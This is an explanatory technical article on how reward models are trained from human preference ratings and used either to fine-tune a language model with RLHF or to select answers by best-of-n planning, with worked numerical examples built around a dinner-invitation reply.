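# Reward models trained on human ratings: how they are built, and their use for fine-tuning or for planning

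## What a reward model is and the two ways to use it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that predicts how highly people would rate that answer. To build one, developers collect human ratings of a language model's answers and train the network to reproduce them, so that it can score answers no person has read. The ratings may be scores, choices between two answers, or rankings of several.

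Developers can use the reward model's score for fine-tuning or for planning. Fine-tuning changes the language model's internal numbers until it produces high-scoring answers without the reward model's help. Planning leaves the language model unchanged and searches for a high-scoring answer each time a user asks something. Fine-tuning is the usual choice, and its most famous form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

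### A language model as a distribution over answers

Suppose a user types, "My neighbour has invited me to dinner on Friday and I can't go. Write a short reply." Many replies would be suitable, and a language model assigns each a probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only four replies are possible, with these invented probabilities.

| Reply | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | "Can't make Friday." | 40% |
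| Warm | "Thank you for asking! Friday doesn't work for me, but I'd love to come another time." | 30% |
| Stiff | "I regret that I shall be unable to attend." | 20% |
| Mistaken | "Lovely, see you on Friday!" | 10% |

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines a language model as a function that maps each prompt x to a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y. Reinforcement-learning researchers call both the distribution and the model a policy.

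The model builds a reply one token at a time rather than choosing from a list of whole replies. A token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

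Drawing an answer this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The software divides the logarithm of each token's probability by the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 100%. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, so a search that samples four replies will usually get four copies of the same one.

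The model calculates the probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a quantity that developers choose, called the loss. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Each training step changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times. Gradient-based planning instead keeps the parameters fixed. It calculates how a score would change if the network's internal representation of an answer changed, and uses that information to adjust the representation.

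### From written examples to ratings

The most direct way to teach a model to give good replies is to show it examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people write answers to prompts, and developers train the model to give those answers a higher probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the written answer. If a person wrote the warm reply, which has a probability of 30%, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Raising the probability to 50% would lower the loss to about 0.69.

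Liu and colleagues list the limits of this method. Good written answers are expensive to collect in large numbers. A model trained on a fixed set of them does not adapt when users' preferences change unless developers retrain it. Many qualities that developers care about, such as tone, politeness or harmlessness, also cannot be reduced to one correct answer.

The dinner invitation shows the last difficulty. The warm reply is the best of the four because it declines clearly, thanks the neighbour, offers another date and doesn't run on. But a formula that rewarded thanks and offers of another date would also give a high score to a page of gushing. Few people could write a rule that covers every such reply, though most could choose between two of them in seconds. Liu and colleagues likewise observe that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

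One real comparison comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on the answers of 21 language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that this was true as of its last update and that the user should check for newer information. The participant preferred the longer answer. The record contains only that preference, so the reason could be the correct name, the caution, or both.

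A reward model is a scoring function r(x, y) learned from many such records. For the dinner prompt, it might give the curt reply 0.5, the warm reply 2.0, the stiff reply 1.0 and the mistaken reply −3.0. The predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to all four would not change them. The usual assumption about how these differences translate into choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the warm reply's 1.5-point lead over the curt one means that raters would prefer it in about 82% of comparisons.

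OpenAI combined these pieces in InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on written examples, trained a reward model on human preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored higher. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The improvement can't be attributed to the reward model alone, because the original GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on the written examples either.

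### Changing the model or searching on each prompt

Once the reward model is built, the developer of the dinner-reply assistant can use it for fine-tuning or for planning. Fine-tuning would change the assistant's parameters to make the warm reply more probable, say 60% instead of 30%. The assistant would then sample one reply as before and no longer need the reward model. Planning would keep that probability at 30%, but the assistant might sample four replies and return the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-n, with n = 4 here. The chance that at least one of the four samples is the warm reply is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

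Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, distinguish the two uses by how long the reward's effect lasts. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the model's parameters, and this lasting change carries over to other tasks. In search, the reward only guides work on a single problem, while the parameters stay fixed. They call this kind of search "planning", a broad definition that includes best-of-n, methods that score unfinished answers and abandon the weak ones, and gradient-based methods that refine an internal representation before the model generates any text.

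| | Fine-tuning | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The policy's parameters, for all later prompts | The answer to the current prompt only |
| When the developer pays | Mostly once, before release | Again on every prompt |
| What must be running when a user asks | The policy | The policy and the reward model |

The lasting changes made by fine-tuning can help or harm. Because the same parameters serve every prompt, an assistant that has learned to decline dinner invitations warmly may also decline a wedding invitation warmly, even though no such prompt came up in training. It may also get worse at something else. Wei and colleagues point to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it acquires new ones, and note that search with fixed parameters avoids this risk. However, planning has to start afresh with each prompt. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference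 Data* (2026) estimates that answering with best-of-n takes n times as much computation as generating a single sample.

A company that rents a language model through a restricted interface cannot change the model's parameters, so it cannot use a reward model for fine-tuning. It can still request several answers and score them with its own reward model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) concerns this situation, where the user has only sampled answers to work with.

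Developers can also combine the two uses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes rejection sampling, in which a model produces several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best ones become examples for further training. This search happens during training, so it adds no computation when people use the model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts two more elaborate combinations. One trains the policy to imitate the results of a search, so that a single sample is enough afterwards. The other keeps running best-of-n for users and trains the policy to produce good sets of candidates for it. These combinations make it harder to judge which use is better, because a fine-tuned model's quality may come from an earlier search.

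### Measuring movement with KL divergence

Both uses change which answers users see. To say by how much, researchers need a starting point and a measure of distance. The starting point is the reference model, meaning the policy as it stood before anyone applied the reward model to it. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one prompt it is

KL = Σ π(y | x) × ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

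where the sum runs over all answers, π is the new distribution and π_ref the reference model's. In words: take the answers that the new policy gives, ask how many times likelier each has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The unit is the nat. Two identical distributions are zero nats apart.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the probabilities of the four replies from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 20, 60, 15 and 5%. The warm reply's probability doubles, which contributes 0.6 × ln 2, or 0.416. The curt reply's probability halves, which contributes 0.2 × ln 0.5, or −0.139. The stiff reply adds −0.043 and the mistaken one −0.035, for a total of about 0.20 nats. A policy that always gave the warm reply would be much further from the original, at ln (1 / 0.3), or 1.20 nats.

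Planning also changes the distribution of replies, though it doesn't change the model's parameters. If the assistant returns the best of four samples, users see the warm reply 76% of the time, the stiff one 18%, the curt one 6% and the mistaken one almost never. That distribution is about 0.57 nats from the reference model. *RewardBench 2* notes that this distance can be measured in general for best-of-n as well as for a policy trained with reinforcement learning, so the two uses can be compared on the same scale.

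A reward model learns from ratings of a particular range of answers. Liu and colleagues warn that a model that predicts ratings well within that range may not do so for the answers a changed policy produces, some of which may have been rare or absent when people gave their ratings. For this reason, RLHF commonly maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the changed policy and the original one.

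### Three meanings of "efficient"

In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that using the reward model for planning would be "much more efficient" than using it to fine-tune a system's parameters (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He favoured planning that follows gradients through a continuous representation of the answer, and he considered generating many answers and keeping the best one a waste of computation.

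His remark most likely refers to computation. Wei and colleagues estimate that answering one prompt takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token the policy handles, plus the same for the network that scores the answers, plus the computation for any outside check. By that estimate, a 50-token reply from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 800 billion operations, and four replies take 3.2 trillion before any scoring. Fine-tuning avoids the repeated sampling but requires a lot of computation beforehand. Which method takes less computation overall therefore depends on how many prompts the model will answer and how much search each one needs.

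Human ratings are a separate resource, and collecting them is slow and expensive. One use of the reward model would have an advantage here if it reached the same quality with fewer ratings. Both uses can start from the same reward model, and so from the same ratings, but one will need more ratings if it requires a more accurate reward model, or fresh ratings once the answers have drifted. LeCun also complained in the interview that reinforcement learning is "incredibly inefficient in terms of samples". In RLHF, this inefficiency mainly uses up computation rather than human ratings, because most of the samples are answers that the language model writes and the reward model scores, without a person reading them.

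The remaining sense of the word is the quality gained per nat of movement away from the reference model. With the invented scores for the dinner replies, the reference model averages 0.7 points. The fine-tuned policy at 0.20 nats averages 1.3, a gain of 0.6 points. Always giving the warm reply adds another 0.7 points but moves the policy a further 1.0 nats, so the gain per nat falls from about 3 points to 0.7. A method can do well by this measure and still need a lot of computation, or the reverse.

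Those figures are scores, however, and a score is only a proxy for quality. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation* shows the difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a general-purpose reward model chose among answers from three language models. The scores alone were not enough to determine how many samples to draw. That requires a separate estimate of the quality of the chosen answers.

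## Training a reward model from human ratings

Developers build a reward model in five steps. They choose prompts, sample candidate answers, collect people's judgements of those answers, train a network to reproduce the judgements, and set the zero point of its scores. A mistake in any step can make the scores a worse proxy for quality, which can harm both fine-tuning and planning.

### Choosing prompts and answers

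The prompts should resemble what users will ask. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model, with at most 200 from each. Customers had rarely sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so for the first version of InstructGPT, OpenAI asked its labellers, the contractors who rated the answers, to write prompts. OpenAI trained the reward model on ratings of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

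Nvidia built a public dataset, *HelpSteer2*, for the same purpose. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) drew over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, where people post their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from each so that common requests would not crowd out rare ones. They removed prompts that contained code or were not in English because their raters could not judge the answers. The dataset therefore gives a reward model almost no rated code to learn from, so any ability it has to judge code must come mainly from the network's earlier training on text.

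The candidate answers have to differ enough for a rater to tell them apart. Wang, Dong and colleagues took the two answers to each prompt from different sources, mostly Nvidia models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. People wrote about 6% of the answers.

Another common method is to sample N answers from one model, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either a random answer or the worst one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* analyses the effect of N. A larger N widens the quality gap within each pair, so each label gives a clearer signal, but it also concentrates the comparisons on the extremes. If the four dinner replies were the candidates, pairing best with worst would set the warm reply against the mistaken one, and nobody would compare the curt reply with the stiff one. The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating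 answers uses most of the budget.

### Scores, choices and rankings

Raters can score each answer on a fixed scale, for example 3 out of 4 for helpfulness. A score should mean the same thing for every prompt, which makes it more informative than a choice between two answers. However, raters use scales differently, and a coarse scale hides small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both scores and choices for the HelpSteer2 answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

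Choosing between two answers captures these small differences but doesn't record how large they are. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore gave raters six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, and a seventh for pairs in which both answers were too bad to compare.

A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise choices, because each answer can be paired with K − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. If a rater ranks the dinner replies warm, stiff, curt, mistaken, from best to worst, the ranking gives six pairs: warm beats the other three, stiff beats curt and mistaken, and curt beats mistaken. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs.

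These pairs are correlated, since misplacing one answer in a ranking can make several of them wrong. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also saved computation, because the network had to process each answer only once instead of once for every pair containing it.

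Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did not let raters declare two answers equally good, to make them look harder for differences. Disagreement between raters still produced ties. For example, if two raters find the first answer slightly better and a third finds the second slightly better, the average rounds to zero. The team dropped all ties, 22% of the samples, as too uncertain to learn from.

Dropping ties leaves the training data without examples of equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* tests how reward models score such answers, using prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green. Instead of dropping ties, developers can count each one as half a win for each answer, which teaches the model to score the two equally.

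### How far raters agree

OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, whose ratings OpenAI did not use for training, agreed on 77.3%. Choosing at random would give 50%. This disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict an individual's choice.

The limit on how well a reward model can predict a single rater's choices depends on how disagreement is spread across comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard, an agreement rate of 73% would mean each rater sided with the majority about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. If some comparisons were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, even a perfect predictor would match a single rater only 73% of the time. The actual limit is between 73% and 84%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4%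 of the choices of labellers whose ratings they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from disagreement between people.

Researchers often measure agreement between numerical scores with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Nvidia used a version that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. In the first round of HelpSteer2, kappa was 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence. Clearer instructions, extra raters and the removal of unreliable ones raised kappa for helpfulness to 0.706. Discarding answers on which raters still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. In HelpSteer2-Preference, similar filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

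Some of this improvement comes from the filtering itself, since discarding judgements that disagree raises the agreement among the rest even if no rater has become more careful. Nvidia and its contractor excluded about half of all HelpSteer2 annotations, and Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement reflects personal preference, not error. The filtered data gives a cleaner signal but contains less information about where people differ.

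Human disagreement does not explain all the difficulty, though. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices between chatbot answers. None reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the researchers added four features (the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how closely it matched the prompt), the best score rose to 0.84. All four can be computed from text the models had already read, so the models had been missing usable information. As with the PRISM question about South Africa, a choice doesn't record the rater's reasons, so the network has to infer them from many examples.

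### The network that returns the score

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, which already represents a great deal about grammar, facts and style. The network computes a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and the answer. The list has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. In an ordinary language model, the final layer turns this list into a probability for each possible next token.

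For a reward model, developers remove that final layer and attach one that returns a single number. It multiplies each entry in the list by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂ + … + η_dφ_d

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the entries computed from prompt x and answer y, and η₁ to η_d are the weights. Developers typically use the list at the last token, by which point the network has read the whole answer. Training then adjusts the new weights and usually the parameters of the underlying network.

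The new layer is tiny, but the whole reward model can be large. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because this saved computation and training at the larger size could be unstable. Nvidia trained reward models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters on HelpSteer2. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used reward models with 27 billion parameters to train a policy with 8 billion.

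Small reward models can do well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.7 billion parameters that averaged 75.2 points over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Better data made up for the difference in size, but size still helped when the data stayed the same. The average for their reward models built on the Qwen3 family rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. The extra size adds more computation in planning than in fine-tuning, because planning runs the reward model on every prompt.

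### From choices to a loss

Training needs a loss that connects the network's scores to the raters' choices. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a strength, e^r, and assumes that the probability of a rater picking answer A is A's share of the combined strength:

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / [e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))]

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^(r_A) gives the second, which is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two scores.

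Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another 0.2. Their strengths are e^1.2, or about 3.32, and e^0.2, or about 1.22. The model therefore predicts that raters will prefer the first answer in 3.32 / 4.54, or 73%, of comparisons between the two.

Good parameters make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. For a single comparison, the loss is

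loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the rater in the example picks the first answer, which the model scored higher, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks the second answer, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

Let p be the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the chosen answer's score and +(1 − p) with respect to the rejected answer's score. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by equal amounts. For example, suppose two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. If the rater chooses the higher-scoring answer, 1 − p is 0.27 and the scores change to about 1.23 and 0.17. If the rater chooses the other answer, 1 − p is 0.73 and the scores change to about 1.13 and 0.27.

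Over many comparisons, these pushes can balance. If 73 out of 100 raters pick the first answer, the gap between the scores settles at 1.0, where the total push in favour of that answer (73 × 0.27) equals the total push against it (27 × 0.73). If every rater picks the first answer, the pushes never balance, and continued training keeps widening the gap. Training changes the scores indirectly, by changing the network's parameters. Similar answers share much of the same internal representation, so a change prompted by one pair also moves the scores of answers that nobody has rated.

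Adding a constant c to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, the loss or the gradient, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 2.0 for a reply about dinner and 1.0 for an answer about tax doesn't show that the dinner reply is better. Best-of-n is unaffected because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

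Developers normalise the scores to remove some of this freedom. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores by the same amount, so that the answers its labellers had written averaged zero. This does not make scores for different prompts comparable. One remedy is to ask raters to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. Those experiments used an existing reward model instead of human raters, so people may find the task harder than the results suggest.

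Giving each answer a single score also has limits that normalisation can't fix. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce that pattern. If half the raters always prefer the curt dinner reply and the other half always prefer the warm one, the model will give both replies the same score, although no rater considers them equal.

### Regression, written critiques and rubrics

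Developers can use regression to train a reward model directly on numerical ratings. The reward models that Wang, Dong and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 output five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted score and the raters' score, so predicting 2.5 when the raters gave 3 gives a loss of 0.25. Regression makes scores comparable across prompts, and the separate verbosity score helps the model distinguish long answers from good ones. However, the method depends on raters using the scale consistently.

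The two methods were hard to compare until Nvidia had both kinds of judgement for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter network in several ways and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that check whether a reward model favours the better of two answers.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
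| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Generating only the name of the better answer | 90.0 |
| Generating a written justification, then a choice | 88.1 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly raters preferred the chosen answer, which has the same effect as repeating the pair that many times. Chance can shift a score by about half a point on a test of this size, so the 0.3-point difference between regression and weighted Bradley-Terry is too small to show which is better. The gain from combining them is also modest. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* reports that ordinary classifiers, a simpler method, generally did better than Bradley-Terry models in its tests.

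A judge that writes a critique before its verdict gives reasons a person can check. In the Nvidia experiment, however, learning to write justifications made the verdicts less accurate. Later judges, trained to reason through problems at length, did much better on tasks where checking the work matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared their best standard 8-billion-parameter reward model with OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of responses. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini chose correctly in every coding pair, while the reward model did so in 78.6% of them. The reward model was more accurate on knowledge questions, choosing correctly in 76.6% of pairs compared with 67.5% for o3-mini.

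Critiques take more computation because the judge has to generate text, while a reward model processes the answer once and returns a number. A judge that only picks the better of two answers also needs at least n − 1 comparisons to find the best of n. Critiques are a bigger problem for gradient-based planning, which needs a score that changes smoothly as the answer's representation changes. A score based on a critique sampled word by word doesn't change smoothly.

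Rubrics divide quality into written criteria, and a language model scores an answer on each one. Developers can see where an answer lost points, and they can change a criterion without collecting new ratings. But someone has to choose the criteria and weight them. Rubrics seem to help with ties, where a question has several right answers. On these questions in *RewardBench 2*, LMUnit, a rubric-based judge with 72 billion parameters, scored 90.1, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 81.2. The Skywork model had the higher average overall.

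### From 5,000 choices to 26 million pairs

The modern method dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. According to *B-Pref* (2021), their network predicted a reward for each moment of a clip, and they applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the clips' total rewards. Collecting 5,000 choices took about five hours of human work, which *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) priced at roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

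Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). People compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the original human writers and several other sources. The team trained a reward model on these choices, used reinforcement learning to improve the policy, and could then repeat the cycle with new summaries. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from summarization to the wide range of requests that customers sent. In 2023, Meta used over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models.

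Skywork-Reward-V2 shows that preference datasets have grown much further and that only a small share of the judgements now comes directly from people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 kinds of public source and used 26 million of them for training. They used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and put most of their effort into deciding which of the existing labels to trust.

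The first stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. The team then retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each checked pair that the current reward model got wrong. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer as the model's confidence rose, with three for a pair it predicted with 73% probability and one at 95%. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide, and the team trained the next reward model on the results.

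No person took part in the second stage. The team kept a remaining pair if the reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 50%, and otherwise asked language models to decide. The team also filtered the pairs with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. This procedure could favour pairs that confirm what the model already predicts, but many of the discarded labels were wrong by the standard of the benchmarks the team used. The average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6 when the team reversed the labels of the discarded pairs and added them to the training data.

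In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. In a test of one round, human filtering raised the model's score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models without human examples raised it by only 0.1.

A separate experiment suggests that careful checking mattered more than simply involving humans. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, which could be noise because the groups of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points. When annotators also had search engines, language-model assistants and guidelines for each pair, the gain was 3.2 points.

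### TIGER and the ratings of individual researchers

Skywork-Reward-V2 merges judgements from many people into one scale. TIGER instead trains a separate reward model for each rater, to help a language model propose research ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. Gu and colleagues had five language models produce 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also served as raters, so only two of the five sets of ratings are human.

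The training loss combines ranking with regression. For the ranking part, the team converts the ratings for each request into target shares that add up to 100%, and the reward model learns to reproduce these shares. Ratings of 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1 become shares of about 77, 10.5, 10.5, 1.4 and 0.2%, so tied ideas get equal targets. The regression part, which is smaller, pulls the predicted scores towards the ratings themselves.

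The team then tested how often each reward model put two ideas in the order that a given researcher had, leaving out ties.

| Whose ratings | Own reward model | Other researcher's reward model | Reward models trained on language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

The model trained on each researcher's own ratings predicted that researcher's preferences best, but the other researcher's model came within 1.9 points in one case and 5.3 in the other. The comparison also favours each researcher's own model, because the team used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep. The gap between models trained on human ratings and those trained on language models' ratings is much wider. The model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted PhD 2's preferences worse than chance. Some of that gap may come from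 the inputs, since the models trained on language models' ratings also received a review of the literature. Even so, the table supports using human ratings more strongly than it supports training a separate model for each of these two researchers.

Gu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter policy for each rater. The reward was the taste score minus penalties for excessive length, bad formatting, and weaknesses that a rubric-based judge found in the idea's faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Before scoring, another language model rewrote each idea in neutral language so that the policy could not raise its taste score just by sounding persuasive.

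The researchers then chose between their own policy's ideas and those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. PhD 1 preferred their own policy's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce results at least this high about 10% and 29% of the time, so the human results are encouraging but weak. The language-model raters preferred their own policies to GPT-4.1 in 43 to 52 of 76 pairs. They also preferred their own policies to those trained for the other language-model raters in all six comparisons.

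Terra preferred the policy trained with the full reward to one trained without the taste score in 51 of 76 pairs, and to one trained without the rubric-based judge in 69 of 76. For this rater, the general rubric mattered more than the personal reward model.

Terra also compared fine-tuning with planning. It chose the fine-tuned policy's ideas in 60 of 76 pairs over the best of eight ideas from the original model, as selected by the reward model trained on Terra's ratings. But that search used only the taste score, while the fine-tuned policy was trained on both the taste score and the rubric. The policy trained without the rubric-based judge won 7 of 76 pairs against the full version, fewer than the 16 that the best-of-eight search won. This comparison is indirect and relies on a single language model as judge, but it suggests that the rubric, more than fine-tuning itself, may account for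 the 60 wins.

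## Fine-tuning a language model with the reward model

Besides a reward model, fine-tuning needs an objective and an algorithm that changes the parameters of the language model, called the policy, to improve that objective. The usual objective combines a high average score with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The usual algorithms sample answers from the policy, score them, and make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

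### The objective

For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's answers, π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive number that developers choose. Training averages this quantity over many prompts.

β works as a price, in points per nat. In the dinner example, the reference model averages 0.7 points. A policy that gives the warm reply 60% of the time averages 1.3 points and lies 0.20 nats away, while one that always gives the warm reply averages 2.0 points and lies 1.20 nats away. With β = 1, the objective comes to 0.7, 1.1 and 0.8 for these three policies, so the moderate change is best. With β = 0.1, it comes to 0.7, 1.28 and 1.88, so always giving the warm reply is best.

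Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers that the reward model can judge accurately, and stops it from giving one high-scoring answer every time. These effects do not settle whether the penalty also prevents over-optimisation.

Developers often subtract the penalty from each answer's score before training on it. The adjusted score is r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and its average over the policy's answers equals the objective above. If β is 0.1 and fine-tuning has doubled the probability of the warm reply, the reply's score drops from 2.0 to about 1.93. An answer that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a small bonus.

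### One training step

Suppose training begins with the original dinner policy. The software samples four replies to the invitation and gets the curt one twice, the warm one once and the stiff one once. The reward model scores each reply. The policy is still identical to the reference model, so there is no penalty yet.

The software then subtracts a baseline from each reply's score to get that reply's advantage. The baseline is an estimate of the policy's usual score on this prompt. A simple baseline is the average score of the other three replies.

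| Sampled reply | Score | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 |
| Curt | 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 |
| Warm | 2.0 | 0.67 | +1.33 |
| Stiff | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Finally, the software changes the parameters to make the tokens in replies with a positive advantage more likely and those in replies with a negative advantage less likely, weighting each reply in proportion to its advantage. If the policy had only one parameter per reply, the logarithm of that reply's unnormalised probability, a step of size 0.3 would raise the probability of the warm reply from 30% to about 33% and lower that of the curt reply from 40% to about 36%.

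The mistaken reply is by far the worst of the four, but its probability would stay at about 10% because it wasn't sampled. Training can penalise it directly only after the policy has produced it, which is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many samples.

The baseline makes each update depend less on which replies happen to be sampled. All four sampled scores are positive, so without a baseline every sample would push up the probability of its own reply, including the curt one. Over many batches, the warm reply would still gain on average because its push is the strongest, but any single batch would mostly favour whichever replies appeared in it.

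### The score as a weight

The mathematics behind this step is the policy gradient. The average score is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all possible answers. Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is the sum of r(x, y) × ∇π(y | x), which has far too many terms to compute. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ln π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced by π × ∇ln π:

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[ r(x, y) × ∇ln π(y | x) ]

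The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so we can estimate it from a handful of samples. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses this estimate directly to update the policy.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. This argument requires that the baseline for an answer not depend on that answer, which is why the example averaged only the other three scores.

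An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the formula gives every token in an answer the same weight. In the warm reply, "Thank" and "Friday" get equal credit for the 1.33-point advantage, regardless of how much each contributed.

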